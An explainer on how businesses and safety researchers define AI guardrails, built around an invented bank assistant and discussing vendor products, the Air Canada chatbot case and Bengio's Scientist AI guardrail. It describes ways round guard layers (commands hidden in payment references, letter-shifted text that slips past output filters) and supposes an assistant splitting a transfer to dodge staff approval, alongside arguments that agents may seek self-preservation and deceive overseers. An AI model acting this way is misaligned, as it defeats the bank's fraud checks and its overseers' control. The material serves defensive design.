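# How businesses and safety researchers define AI guardrails, and how guardrails are built

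## What a guardrail is and where it sits in an AI system

An AI guardrail is a mechanism that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block them, change them or pass them to a person. Most guardrails are used with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One guardrail might scan a customer's message before it reaches the model, and another might scan the model's answer before the customer sees it.

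The term "guardrail" comes from the barriers along a highway that keep vehicles from veering into danger. McKinsey, the consulting firm, introduces AI guardrails with this comparison. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer for IBM, also uses it and adds that the barriers do not slow the car down. Unlike a steel barrier, which treats every car alike, many AI guardrails have to classify text as acceptable or not, and they sometimes get it wrong. They can also cause delays because they check text in real time, which the IBM explainer lists among the difficulties of using them.

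### Three uses of the word

Besides the running mechanism, people use "guardrail" for a company's internal rules on AI and for public rules made by governments.

Within a company, "guardrail" can mean almost anything that keeps the use of AI in order. Krantz and Jonker's definition includes policies and monitoring as well as technical controls. They call AI governance, which aligns an organisation's AI use with its principles and with regulation, a "zeroth" guardrail that underpins the rest. By this definition, a rule against staff pasting customer records into an outside chatbot is a guardrail, even if no software enforces it.

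In politics, "guardrails" means laws or agreements between states rather than software. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) uses the word for the subject of the two governments' first AI dialogue, held in September 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were required, but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China's official account spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). The statement closest to a specific rule came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said both leaders agreed that humans should always take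 part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Thorbecke's column also uses the word in its product sense, for new guardrails that the Chinese company Alibaba unveiled for its latest model.

"Guardrail" here means the running mechanism, the main subject, unless otherwise noted. The other two uses of the word still matter because the mechanism often applies a rule that comes from a company or a state law.

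The technical use of "guardrail" became common among developers in 2023, with three releases. NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Guardrails AI are open-source toolkits for building checks around a model. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes all three, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) compares such systems by whether they check input or output. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, defined guardrails as "a specific way of controlling the output of an LLM". Its examples included avoiding harmful topics, following a set dialogue path and keeping to a particular style of language, so the term covered both preventing harm and enforcing house style from early on.

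### The bank assistant

The running example is an invented assistant, built on an LLM, that a bank offers its customers. It answers questions about opening hours and mortgages, reads the logged-in customer's account data, and can make transfers.

The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools over several steps. The model at its centre produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain details filled in, such as a transfer with its amount and recipient. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function, so the model never touches the bank's systems directly, and a guardrail can act between the request and its execution. OpenAI's guide to building agents separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions. At the bank, a balance lookup fetches data and can expose private information if made by mistake, while a transfer is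 an action that moves money.

A few more terms are needed. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and answers for what it does. The LLM inside the assistant is the guarded model. The bank's policy is its written statement of what it forbids, requires or allows, and for this example it contains four rules:

- The assistant gives no personal investment advice.
- It discloses nothing about other customers.
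- It does not help with fraud.
- A member of staff must approve any transfer above €1,000 to a new recipient.

Ordinary program code can easily check some of these rules, for example by comparing an amount with a limit. Others need a guard model, a separate machine-learning model that checks them. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, a second model screens requests to a customer-support agent. Its only instruction is to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework. When a user asks for the solution to 2x + 3 = 11, the second model returns "true", and the software blocks the request before the support agent starts.

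### The path of one message

A customer writes to the bank's assistant: "Send €1,500 to my new landlord and tell me what I have left."

In the input check, a guard model examines the message for forbidden requests and for attempts to manipulate the assistant. It finds none, so the message goes through. OpenAI lets developers run this check either before the main model or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel is faster, but the main model may already be working when the check finds a problem, so OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the agent is too expensive or risky. Running it first suits an assistant that can move money.

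**Guarded model.** The model processes the message and produces two tool calls, one to look up the balance and one to transfer €1,500 to the landlord's account.

**Tool-call check.** Before either function runs, a check examines its name and details. It allows the lookup because it concerns the customer's own account, but escalates the transfer to a member of staff because it exceeds €1,000 and the recipient is new. In its instructions, OpenAI uses "guardrail" only for the automatic check and calls this step human review. The software records an interruption instead of making the transfer, saves the state of the run, and continues from the same point once someone has approved or rejected the request, which may be much later. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises developers to make the system "fail closed", so that an action does not go ahead when the reviewer is unavailable or takes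 too long, and this advice suits a bank too.

A tool's response may also need a check. A stranger who pays one cent into the customer's account can write anything in the payment reference, including a command to the assistant. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four places to put a check: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

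**Output check.** After staff approve the transfer, the model drafts a reply with the new balance. The draft might also recommend a particular fund for the remaining money. The check would remove that sentence because it breaks the rule on investment advice, then send the rest. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a blunter check in IBM's own product, which replaces flagged output with the notice "Potentially harmful text removed" and answers a rejected input with a fixed message.

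Other messages would lead to other verdicts. The table gives an example of each for the bank.

| Check | Allow | Block | Rewrite | Escalate to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A question about opening hours | A request for help in opening an account under a false name | A card number masked before the model receives it | A customer who writes that someone is forcing them to pay |
| Tool call | A lookup of the customer's own balance | A lookup of another customer's balance | A request for the full account history, cut down to the last month | €1,500 to a new recipient |
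| Tool response | A list of recent payments | A record that belongs to someone else | A command deleted from a payment reference | A series of payments that looks like fraud |
| Output | The customer's balance | An answer built on another customer's data | Investment advice cut from a sound answer | A reply that admits the bank's liability |

Few products offer exactly these four verdicts. In Foundry, a check on a model can either add a note to flagged content or add a note and block it, while a check on an agent can only do both. The tool guardrails in OpenAI's software kit for agents run before and after a tool executes, and the earlier check can reject the call with a message or raise an error that halts the run. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate scheme for policies on agents, is closest to the table because its policies can allow, warn, deny or escalate. It has eight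 checkpoints, including the agent's start-up and shutdown and the moments before and after each model call.

A check covers only the part of the system where someone has put it. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a developer who has turned on violence detection for an agent's input and output but not for its tools. Foundry then does not scan the tool calls or tool responses. The underlying model's settings do not fill the gap, because the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. OpenAI describes a similar gap in chains of agents, where input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. If the bank's assistant passed payment requests to a second, specialised agent, neither kind of check would examine the transfer itself. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

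A check can also run in the right place and still misclassify an item. It may let through a forbidden item (a missed violation), such as a fraudulent request in innocent wording, or stop a permitted one (a wrongful block), such as a worried customer's question about how card fraud works. Many guard models produce a score, and the deployer sets the threshold above which it counts as a violation. According to Krantz and Jonker, a lower threshold catches more problems but flags more safe content, and a higher one does the reverse.

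### Alignment training, system prompts and access permissions

Guardrails are one of several ways to control what an AI system does, and writers draw the boundaries differently.

In alignment training, developers change the model itself, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it tends to refuse harmful requests on its own. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged and checks it from outside. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes guardrails, which work at run time, from methods that alter the training data or the model's design. Rebedea and colleagues use "rails" for both, calling the results of training "embedded" rails and the checks that a developer adds later "programmable" rails. They say a deployer cannot easily change embedded rails, while programmable rails work with different models and can be inspected.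 If the bank lowers its limit for unapproved transfers from €1,000 to €500, it can change one number in a guardrail without retraining the model.

Rebedea and colleagues also measured how much checks add to a model that already has alignment training. They gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts from existing datasets. Without the added checks, the model refused 93% of the harmful prompts. With checks on both input and output, the system blocked almost 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Training evidently accounted for most of the refusals, but the checks stopped most of the harmful prompts it missed. They advise developers to use both alignment training and checks, and not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

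A system prompt is a block of instructions that the deployer places ahead of the conversation, such as "You are the bank's assistant. Do not give investment advice." The guarded model receives these instructions along with the customer's message. Nothing outside the model enforces them, so a customer who finds wording that gets the model to disregard them faces no further check. Even so, *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes guardrails as constraints between users and models that developers usually set through system prompts. Rebedea and colleagues likewise call prompting the most common way to add user-defined rails. The input and output checks in NeMo Guardrails are also prompts, which instruct an LLM to vet a message. They differ from a system prompt because the vetting is a separate step, and the surrounding software acts on the result regardless of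 what the guarded model has produced.

Access permissions limit what the assistant can reach. If the bank gives it a credential that opens only the logged-in customer's records, no message can make it fetch another customer's balance, and no guard model has to recognise the attempt. Permissions do not prevent misuse of access that the assistant properly has, so one that lets a customer pay rent through the assistant may also let the customer pay a swindler.

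Salesforce's *What Are AI Guardrails?* counts permissions for data and actions among the guardrails an agent needs, on the grounds that a text filter does not govern a system that retrieves data and acts on it. Krantz and Jonker include access controls and encryption as "infrastructure guardrails". OpenAI treats access controls as separate from guardrails and tells developers to enforce limits on files, networks and identities independently of guardrails and human review. The narrower usage, which excludes permissions, is safer for a deployer reviewing its defences, because a bank that counted permissions as guardrails could truthfully report that its assistant had guardrails even if nothing examined any message or transfer.

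## The business definition: enforcing an organisation's policies

McKinsey defines AI guardrails as systems that keep a company's AI tools working in line with "organizational standards, policies, and values". Under this definition, the company decides what is acceptable, so an answer can be unacceptable even if it would hurt nobody. The definition also covers harmful content, since few companies want a chatbot that insults their customers. McKinsey expects guardrails to benefit the company by protecting against attacks, helping with regulation, building trust and even giving a competitive advantage.

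### McKinsey's five types

McKinsey sorts guardrails by the risk they address. The examples below apply its five types to the bank assistant.

- Appropriateness guardrails filter out toxic, harmful, biased or stereotyped content before customers see it. One would stop a reply that mocked a customer for being overdrawn.
- Hallucination guardrails look for false or misleading statements, which language models can produce in fluent and confident prose. One would catch an interest rate that the bank does not offer.
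- Regulatory-compliance guardrails test content against the law, whether general or specific to an industry. The bank's ban on personal investment advice belongs here, because many countries regulate such advice.
- Alignment guardrails check that content meets users' expectations and keeps to its main purpose. One would stop the assistant from writing a customer's wedding speech.
- Validation guardrails check that content contains, or does not contain, specified information. One might require every mortgage quote to state when the offer expires.

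Validation comes last in McKinsey's sequence, and after it a person reviews flagged or ambiguous cases.

McKinsey uses "alignment" more narrowly than AI safety researchers, who usually mean that a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. For McKinsey, it means that a model's output keeps to its intended purpose, for example by staying consistent with the brand. The wedding speech would fail this check although it endangers no one. An explanation of how to disguise a fraudulent payment might pass if it were written in the bank's house style, because the topic is banking. Buyers who see "alignment guardrails" in a product description should therefore find out which meaning the seller intends.

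### Correcting one faulty answer

McKinsey also divides a guardrail into four components. A checker finds faults, a corrector repairs them, a rail runs the two in a loop, and a guard coordinates the whole process.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant what interest rate a savings account pays. The guarded model drafts this answer: "Your account pays 3.2%. You should move your €10,000 into our Global Equity Fund." The true rate is 2.3%, and the second sentence breaks the rule on investment advice.

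1. The guard takes the draft and starts a rail with two checkers, one for facts and one for investment advice.
2. The first checker compares the rate with the bank's rate table and flags it. The second flags the recommendation.
3. The rail sends the draft to the corrector, which changes the rate to 2.3% and rewrites the second sentence: "Many customers with €10,000 choose our Global Equity Fund."
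4. The rail runs both checkers again. The rate now passes, but the second checker flags the new sentence because it still steers the customer towards the fund.
5. The corrector replaces that sentence with an offer of an appointment with an adviser, and the third round of checks finds nothing.
6. The guard collects the result from the rail, which has logged every round, and delivers the corrected message.

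The loop stops when the text passes every check or when the rail reaches a set limit on corrections. If it reaches the limit, the bank would need a fallback, such as handing the conversation to an employee.

A corrector can save a useful answer that a simple filter would have discarded, but it can also introduce new errors, and the loop catches only those a checker tests for. For example, if the first checker only confirmed that a figure appeared somewhere in the rate table, it would pass a correction that quoted another account's rate.

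The design works for text because the bank can hold back a draft for as many rounds as it needs, but no corrector can undo a transfer that has left the account. McKinsey's explainer, whose references date from 2024, is mostly about generated content and discusses agents mainly as tools that might check and correct other systems' output.

McKinsey's example from practice is a customer-support chatbot at the financial company ING, where guardrails filtered out sensitive information and potentially risky advice. McKinsey reports no error rates, so the example shows what ING wanted its guardrails to do but not how well they worked. McKinsey sells a platform called Iguazio that includes guardrails, and IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sell guardrails too. These companies' documents are good evidence of what businesses mean by the word, but much weaker evidence that the products work.

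### Guardrails as management controls

Krantz and Jonker's definition for IBM is broader than McKinsey's and divides guardrails into four layers: data, models, applications and infrastructure. In the data layer, an organisation removes sensitive information and reduces bias before training begins. The model layer includes fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), validation and continuous monitoring. McKinsey's checkers would sit in the application layer, where software blocks harmful content or restricts what a tool can do.

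The consultancy Thoughtworks defines guardrails almost as broadly. Its *AI guardrails* lists both training-data filtering and reinforcement learning, a common method of alignment training, among the ways guardrails work.

Some business writers also apply the word to committees. Bain's *How control functions can enable AI ambition at scale* divides guardrails into governance, such as councils that centrally approve uses of AI, and controls, such as restrictions on IT systems and access. Bain considers automated controls built into the system the most effective.

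The management sense is clearest in a research briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, which MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* summarised in November 2026. Alan Thorogood, Peter Reynolds and Asif Gill interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations and concluded that companies cannot sustain a separate set of controls for every AI application. They say companies should instead put guardrails in the four domains where oversight has the greatest effect: architecture compliance, innovation management, workforce enablement and supplier governance.

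None of the four is a type of filter. In architecture compliance, for example, one emerging approach gives data, models and agents separate but connected platforms, each with built-in governance. The agent platform logs what agents do, limits what they can access and escalates some decisions to people. This approach includes software checks, but they follow from a management decision about where to put oversight. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how leaders organise such controls, but they cannot show how many faulty answers or actions the controls prevent.

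Management guardrails can also be too strict. For another briefing from the MIT centre, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) interviewed seventeen leaders at a company they call FinCo. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. FinCo also built controls into its platforms, including an internal wrapper for approved language models. A year later, innovation had stalled and the company's comprehensive policy was out of date.

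Researchers at the centre describe governance as having a "floor" and a "ceiling", according to another MIT Sloan article. Governance below the floor exposes a company to risk, while governance above the ceiling creates bottlenecks that lead some employees to use unapproved AI tools. For example, a bank clerk who gives up waiting for a quarterly committee might paste customer records into a public chatbot, where none of the bank's guardrails apply. Krantz and Jonker, citing IBM's own research, report that unapproved AI tools added an average of $670,000 to the cost of a data breach.

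### Microsoft's policies for agents

Microsoft's recent products connect management rules with software checks. Its 18 November 2026 post about the Foundry platform, *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, opens by stating that an agent can "perform perfectly and still violate your organization's policies". Microsoft imagines a company with hundreds of agents that complete their tasks and meet their targets, but the company may still not know whether they run on approved models or use only authorised tools.

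Administrators can set policies in five areas:

- For models, they can restrict use to approved models or publishers and exclude preview versions.
- For agents, they can specify which types of agent are allowed and which software packages, called container images, the agents may run from.
- For tools, they can approve types of tool, connectors and the addresses at which agents reach outside tools.
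- For network destinations, they can limit where an agent may send data.
- For safety controls, they can require guardrails such as harmful-content filters and protection against attempts to manipulate the model.

The first four areas cover the parts a team uses to build an agent and the places the agent can reach. Only the fifth includes preventing harmful content, as one requirement among several. The bank's assistant would violate the bank's policy if it ran on an unapproved preview model, even if every answer were accurate and every transfer legitimate.

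Microsoft uses the name "Foundry Guardrails" only for the controls that act while an agent runs. A separate compliance dashboard shows whether those controls are in place across all of a company's agents. Administrators can use it to find every agent that violates a requirement, and developers can see which policy a particular agent failed. A control can be in place without working, so Microsoft also offers evaluations of the controls and a tool that attacks agents to find failures before outsiders do.

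### What the customer writes in Amazon's product

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. Its Bedrock Guardrails product combines categories that AWS defines with rules that each customer writes. The table sorts the main settings into these two groups, based on AWS's *Create your guardrail* and its more detailed instructions for individual filters.

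| Filter | What AWS supplies | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | How strict to be in each category |
| Denied topics | A format for describing a topic | The topics, up to 30 of them |
| Words | A ready-made profanity filter | Other words or phrases, such as competitors' names |
| Sensitive information | Detection of common kinds of personal data | Additional text patterns, and whether to block or mask a match |
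| Grounding | A comparison of the answer with source material | The source material |
| Automated reasoning | A logical check of the answer | The rules it must obey, written in ordinary language |

For harmful content, the customer can only set the filter's strength, not rewrite the categories. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter rates its confidence that a text belongs to a category as none, low, medium or high. At low strength it blocks only text rated high. At medium strength it also blocks text rated medium, and at high strength it blocks everything except text rated none. The ratings measure how likely the text is to belong to a category, not how severe it is. A mild but unmistakable insult could be blocked at low strength while a veiled threat got through.

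Denied topics give the customer much more control, but within a strict format. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the customer provides a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. In one example, a bank wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The suggested definition covers inquiries and recommendations about managing funds to generate returns, and one sample phrase is "Should I invest in gold?"

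The invented bank's rule is narrower, since it forbids the assistant to give personal investment advice but doesn't stop customers asking about investments. With AWS's definition, the filter might block a customer who only wants to know which savings account pays the most. The bank could switch the filter off for customers' messages and keep it for the assistant's answers, but then it might block the answer about savings accounts instead. Nor could the bank make an exception for its own accounts without going against AWS's guidance, which tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition. It would have to work out a narrower description of what it forbids, even though the product accepts plain language.

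*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, describes a system that separates detection from policy more sharply. Small detectors run in parallel to identify what a text contains, such as a phone number or a passage about health. A Policy Manager then applies the customer's chosen policy to those findings, for instance by masking the phone number or adding a warning. Two companies can therefore use the same detector but respond differently to the same text. DeLuca and colleagues argue that a single solution for everyone is unworkable, and that many existing guardrails are hard to adapt to a company's needs or to changes in its policy.

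Text filters do not cover the bank's fourth rule, on approval for large transfers, because that rule governs an action. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for agents. It blocks tools and network destinations unless the customer allows them, and checks each tool call against approved policies, as Pogorelec reported in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). One early user, the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics, wants to verify that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. The "organisational policies" of such a company are largely rules set by others. LoanLogics also wants a record of the reasons for each decision, in case a regulator or investor challenges one.

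### Who pays for a wrong answer

Legal liability is one reason businesses define guardrails around their own policies. An early Canadian case involving a customer-service chatbot shows that a company may have to pay for a chatbot's ordinary mistake.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

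Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal decided the case on the basis of negligent misrepresentation. That claim succeeds only if the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. Moffatt must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

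Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

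The ruling has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case establishes nothing specific to LLMs.

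The case is still a useful test of what a company needs from a guardrail. The chatbot's reply was polite, relevant and not dangerous, so a filter for harmful content would have let it through. A check that compared the reply with the airline's own bereavement page could have caught the contradiction. McKinsey calls this kind of check a hallucination guardrail, and Amazon calls it a grounding check. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision does not discuss guardrails, but a company that ran such a check would at least have some evidence of care.

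### The same verdict and the correct verdict

McKinsey says that developers build guardrails with techniques ranging from simple rules to LLMs, but that most guardrails are "fully deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If so, most guardrails would behave consistently even when the answers of the model they check vary from one attempt to the next.

McKinsey offers no count to support "most", and current products mix methods. AWS's word filter looks for exact matches, but AWS describes its sensitive information filter as probabilistic and dependent on context. Microsoft's engine for agents combines deterministic rules with classifiers and LLM judgments. DeLuca and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, list inconsistent and unpredictable behaviour among the weaknesses of existing guardrails. McKinsey's own advice also complicates its claim, because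 it recommends rules with "dynamic baselines" that can change with different variables, so an answer that passes under one baseline may fail under another.

Even where the claim holds, it concerns consistency, and a consistent guardrail can make the same mistakes every time. Suppose the bank blocks any answer containing the exact phrase "guaranteed return". The filter correctly blocks "This fund offers a guaranteed return". But it also blocks the sensible warning "No fund offers a guaranteed return", and wrongly allows "You cannot lose money with this fund".

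A classifier can fail in the same way. Calling it "probabilistic" often means that its score estimates how likely a text is to break a rule, but calculating that score need not involve chance. If the bank's threshold is 0.80 and a disguised request for help with fraud scores 0.79, a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will miss that request every time. An LLM used as a judge can add randomness because such models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same message may pass on one attempt and fail on another.

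Repeatability lets the bank's engineers reproduce a mistake, change the rule and confirm that the change worked. They can also show an auditor exactly why a transfer was stopped. But repeatability also means that a fraudster who finds a wording that gets past the filter can use it again and pass it on to others.

The same limit applies to more rigorous systems. AWS presents Greenlight as a way to turn customers' policies into deterministic rules, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. The service uses mathematical logic to check those rules for conflicts and gaps before they take effect. The analyst Frank Dickson welcomes this but points out that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, as reported in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). Dickson adds that the proof assumes connected tools report accurately,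 so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The bank's rule on transfers also depends on accurate information. If a fraudster's account is on the list of known recipients, the rule will always let a €1,500 payment to it through without approval.

A company can also write the mistake into the rule. If Air Canada's chatbot had followed a fixed script that promised refunds after travel, it would have been fully deterministic and would still have misled every customer who asked Moffatt's question.

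## The safety research definition: preventing harmful behaviour

Safety researchers usually define a guardrail by the harm it should prevent, whether or not the deployer has written a rule against it. In the narrower definitions, a guardrail is a filter on a language model's inputs and outputs, used mainly to stop people from misusing the model. Wider definitions also cover harm that an AI agent causes without anyone asking for it.

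### Guardrails as filters

*Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that examines objects such as a user's prompt and the model's answer, and decides whether and how to intervene to make them less risky. For example, if a prompt relates to child exploitation, the guardrail may stop it before the model processes it, or change the answer to make it harmless. *Position* also describes guardrails more simply as filters on LLM inputs or outputs.

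This definition doesn't specify which risks count. Dong and colleagues think deciding this is often the hard part of building a guardrail, because AI regulation differs between countries and data privacy can matter less inside a company than in public. Their list includes hate speech, unfairness, breaches of privacy and copyright, and hallucinations. Preventing one of these risks can conflict with preventing another. For example, a bank that wants to check whether its assistant treats ethnic groups equally may need personal data that its privacy rules forbid it to use.

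*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a longer survey by much the same team, repeats the definition above. It also comes close to the business definition, stating that the primary function of guardrails is to ensure that a model "adheres to an organization's established principles". The survey compares six guardrail tools of the time, including Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, on eight properties. All six address toxic content and hallucination, but none addresses robustness, which broadly means continuing to work when inputs are unusual or manipulated.

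Chen and colleagues describe a guardrail system as a pipeline, with an input module before the guarded model and an output module after it. These modules correspond to the input and output checks on the bank's assistant. Like the bank's output check, the output module can repair an answer instead of rejecting it.

### What a separate filter buys and costs

Checking a model from outside avoids the need to retrain it. Retraining is expensive, and deployers often can't do it because many developers keep their models closed, as Dong and colleagues point out.

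Separation also lets the model's developers improve its general abilities without considering safety constraints, according to Chen and colleagues. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests and can weaken skills it already had. A separate filter avoids those effects on the model, although the filter may itself wrongly block harmless requests. An input filter can also save computing power, because the model doesn't process the requests the filter rejects.

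In other cases the extra modules add computation and delay. An attacker can also exploit the separation, since the filter and the guarded model may interpret a text differently. Suppose a swindler asks the bank's assistant to write a fake security warning with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so that "fraud" becomes "gsbve". If the model can follow the instruction but the output filter cannot decode the result, the filter lets the warning through and the swindler reverses the code. The bank could train its filter to recognise this code, but Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work concluding that no filter can catch every reversible transformation.

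### Harm that starts with the model

A misuse filter is designed to stop harm that starts with the user, but the bank's assistant could also cause harm when the customer has asked for nothing wrong. Suppose the bank trained it to complete as many payments as possible without delay. A customer asks it to send €1,500 to a new landlord, and it splits the payment into two transfers of €750 so that neither needs staff approval. A content filter would not flag anything in the conversation, but the assistant has evaded a safeguard against fraud.

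In this example the bank has set a goal that only roughly matches what it wants, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if far more capable agents had the same problem. They argue that self-preservation and control over resources help with almost any goal, so an agent may come to seek both even if nobody intended it. Such an agent might also deceive the people overseeing it. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models behaved deceptively, but their catastrophic scenarios concern future systems, and they acknowledge that the likelihood is unknown.

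Bengio and colleagues define guardrails as mechanisms that "verify an AI's outputs", including actions as well as text, before those outputs have any effect in the world. They treat guardrails as a form of AI control, which means constraining a system from outside in case developers have failed to give it the right values. The check applies whether the danger comes from a user who wants a weapon or from an agent's own plan.

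### How the Scientist AI guardrail would work

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail based on a system they call Scientist AI. It would estimate how probable statements are and have no goals of its own. One part, the world model, would generate possible explanations of the available data. The other, the inference machine, would use those explanations to calculate the probability of an answer.

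Developers remove goals because a guard model with its own goals might approve harmful actions that served them. LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, traces part of this risk to how developers train current assistants. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the effects of its answers, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

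When another AI proposes an action, the guardrail would work in three steps:

1. The world model generates plausible readings of the safety rule, because rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action violates the rule under those readings.
3. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action. The system can then hand the task to a person or to a simpler AI with narrower limits.

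The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains the mathematics for "theories", which cover both how the world behaves and what counts as harm. The example below simplifies theories to different readings of one rule.

The simplest decision rule averages the risk across all readings:

block if w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ > C

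Here pᵢ is the probability of harm if reading i is correct, wᵢ is how plausible that reading is given the evidence, and C is the threshold. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Averaging can hide a serious warning. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Following the most worried member would avoid this, but a real committee may include someone with a far-fetched theory. The cautious rule therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough:

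block if the largest pᵢ among the plausible readings > C

For example, the bank has a rule that the assistant "does not help with fraud". One customer writes that the bank's security team has phoned and told them to move €900 to a "safe account", which is a common scam. Another wants to pay €900 in rent to a new landlord. The table gives invented probabilities that helping with each payment would break the rule.

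| Reading of the rule | Plausibility | "Safe account" | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant must not help customers to cheat others | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| It must also not make payments that a swindler has tricked a customer into requesting | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| It must not pay anyone whose honesty the bank has not confirmed | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the threshold C is 0.10. For the "safe account", the average chance of harm is 0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 1.00, or about 0.089. This is below C, so the averaging rule allows the payment, even though the second reading is reasonable and gives a 60% chance of harm.

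The cautious rule needs a test of which theories are plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least plausible and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. With α at 0.05, the second reading needs a weight of at least 0.049 (0.05 × 0.98) and passes with 0.10. The third needs 0.05 and fails with 0.02. Among the readings that pass, the highest risk is 0.60 for the "safe account", which the guardrail blocks, and 0.02 for the rent, which it allows.

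The 2025 paper describes the test in slightly different ways. In one passage it recommends estimating the expected harm across readings, while the second step above uses the probability that an action violates "at least one plausible interpretation". That probability is at least 0.60 from the first two readings in the example, so this version would also block the "safe account" payment.

### The price of a cautious rule

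The verdicts depend on α. At 0.15, only the first reading counts as plausible, so the guardrail allows both payments. At 0.01, even the far-fetched third reading counts as plausible, and the guardrail blocks the rent as well.

A small α makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the weight the true theory had before any evidence, the cautious estimate will never fall below the true probability of harm, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. If the true theory started with a weight of 1% and the bank wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.0005. In the example, an α that small would stop customers from paying any new landlord. The proof also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the system calculates the weights exactly.

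The same trade-off appeared when Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a toy simulation with no language model. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn a reward, but an unusually high reward caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the episode. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. For values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

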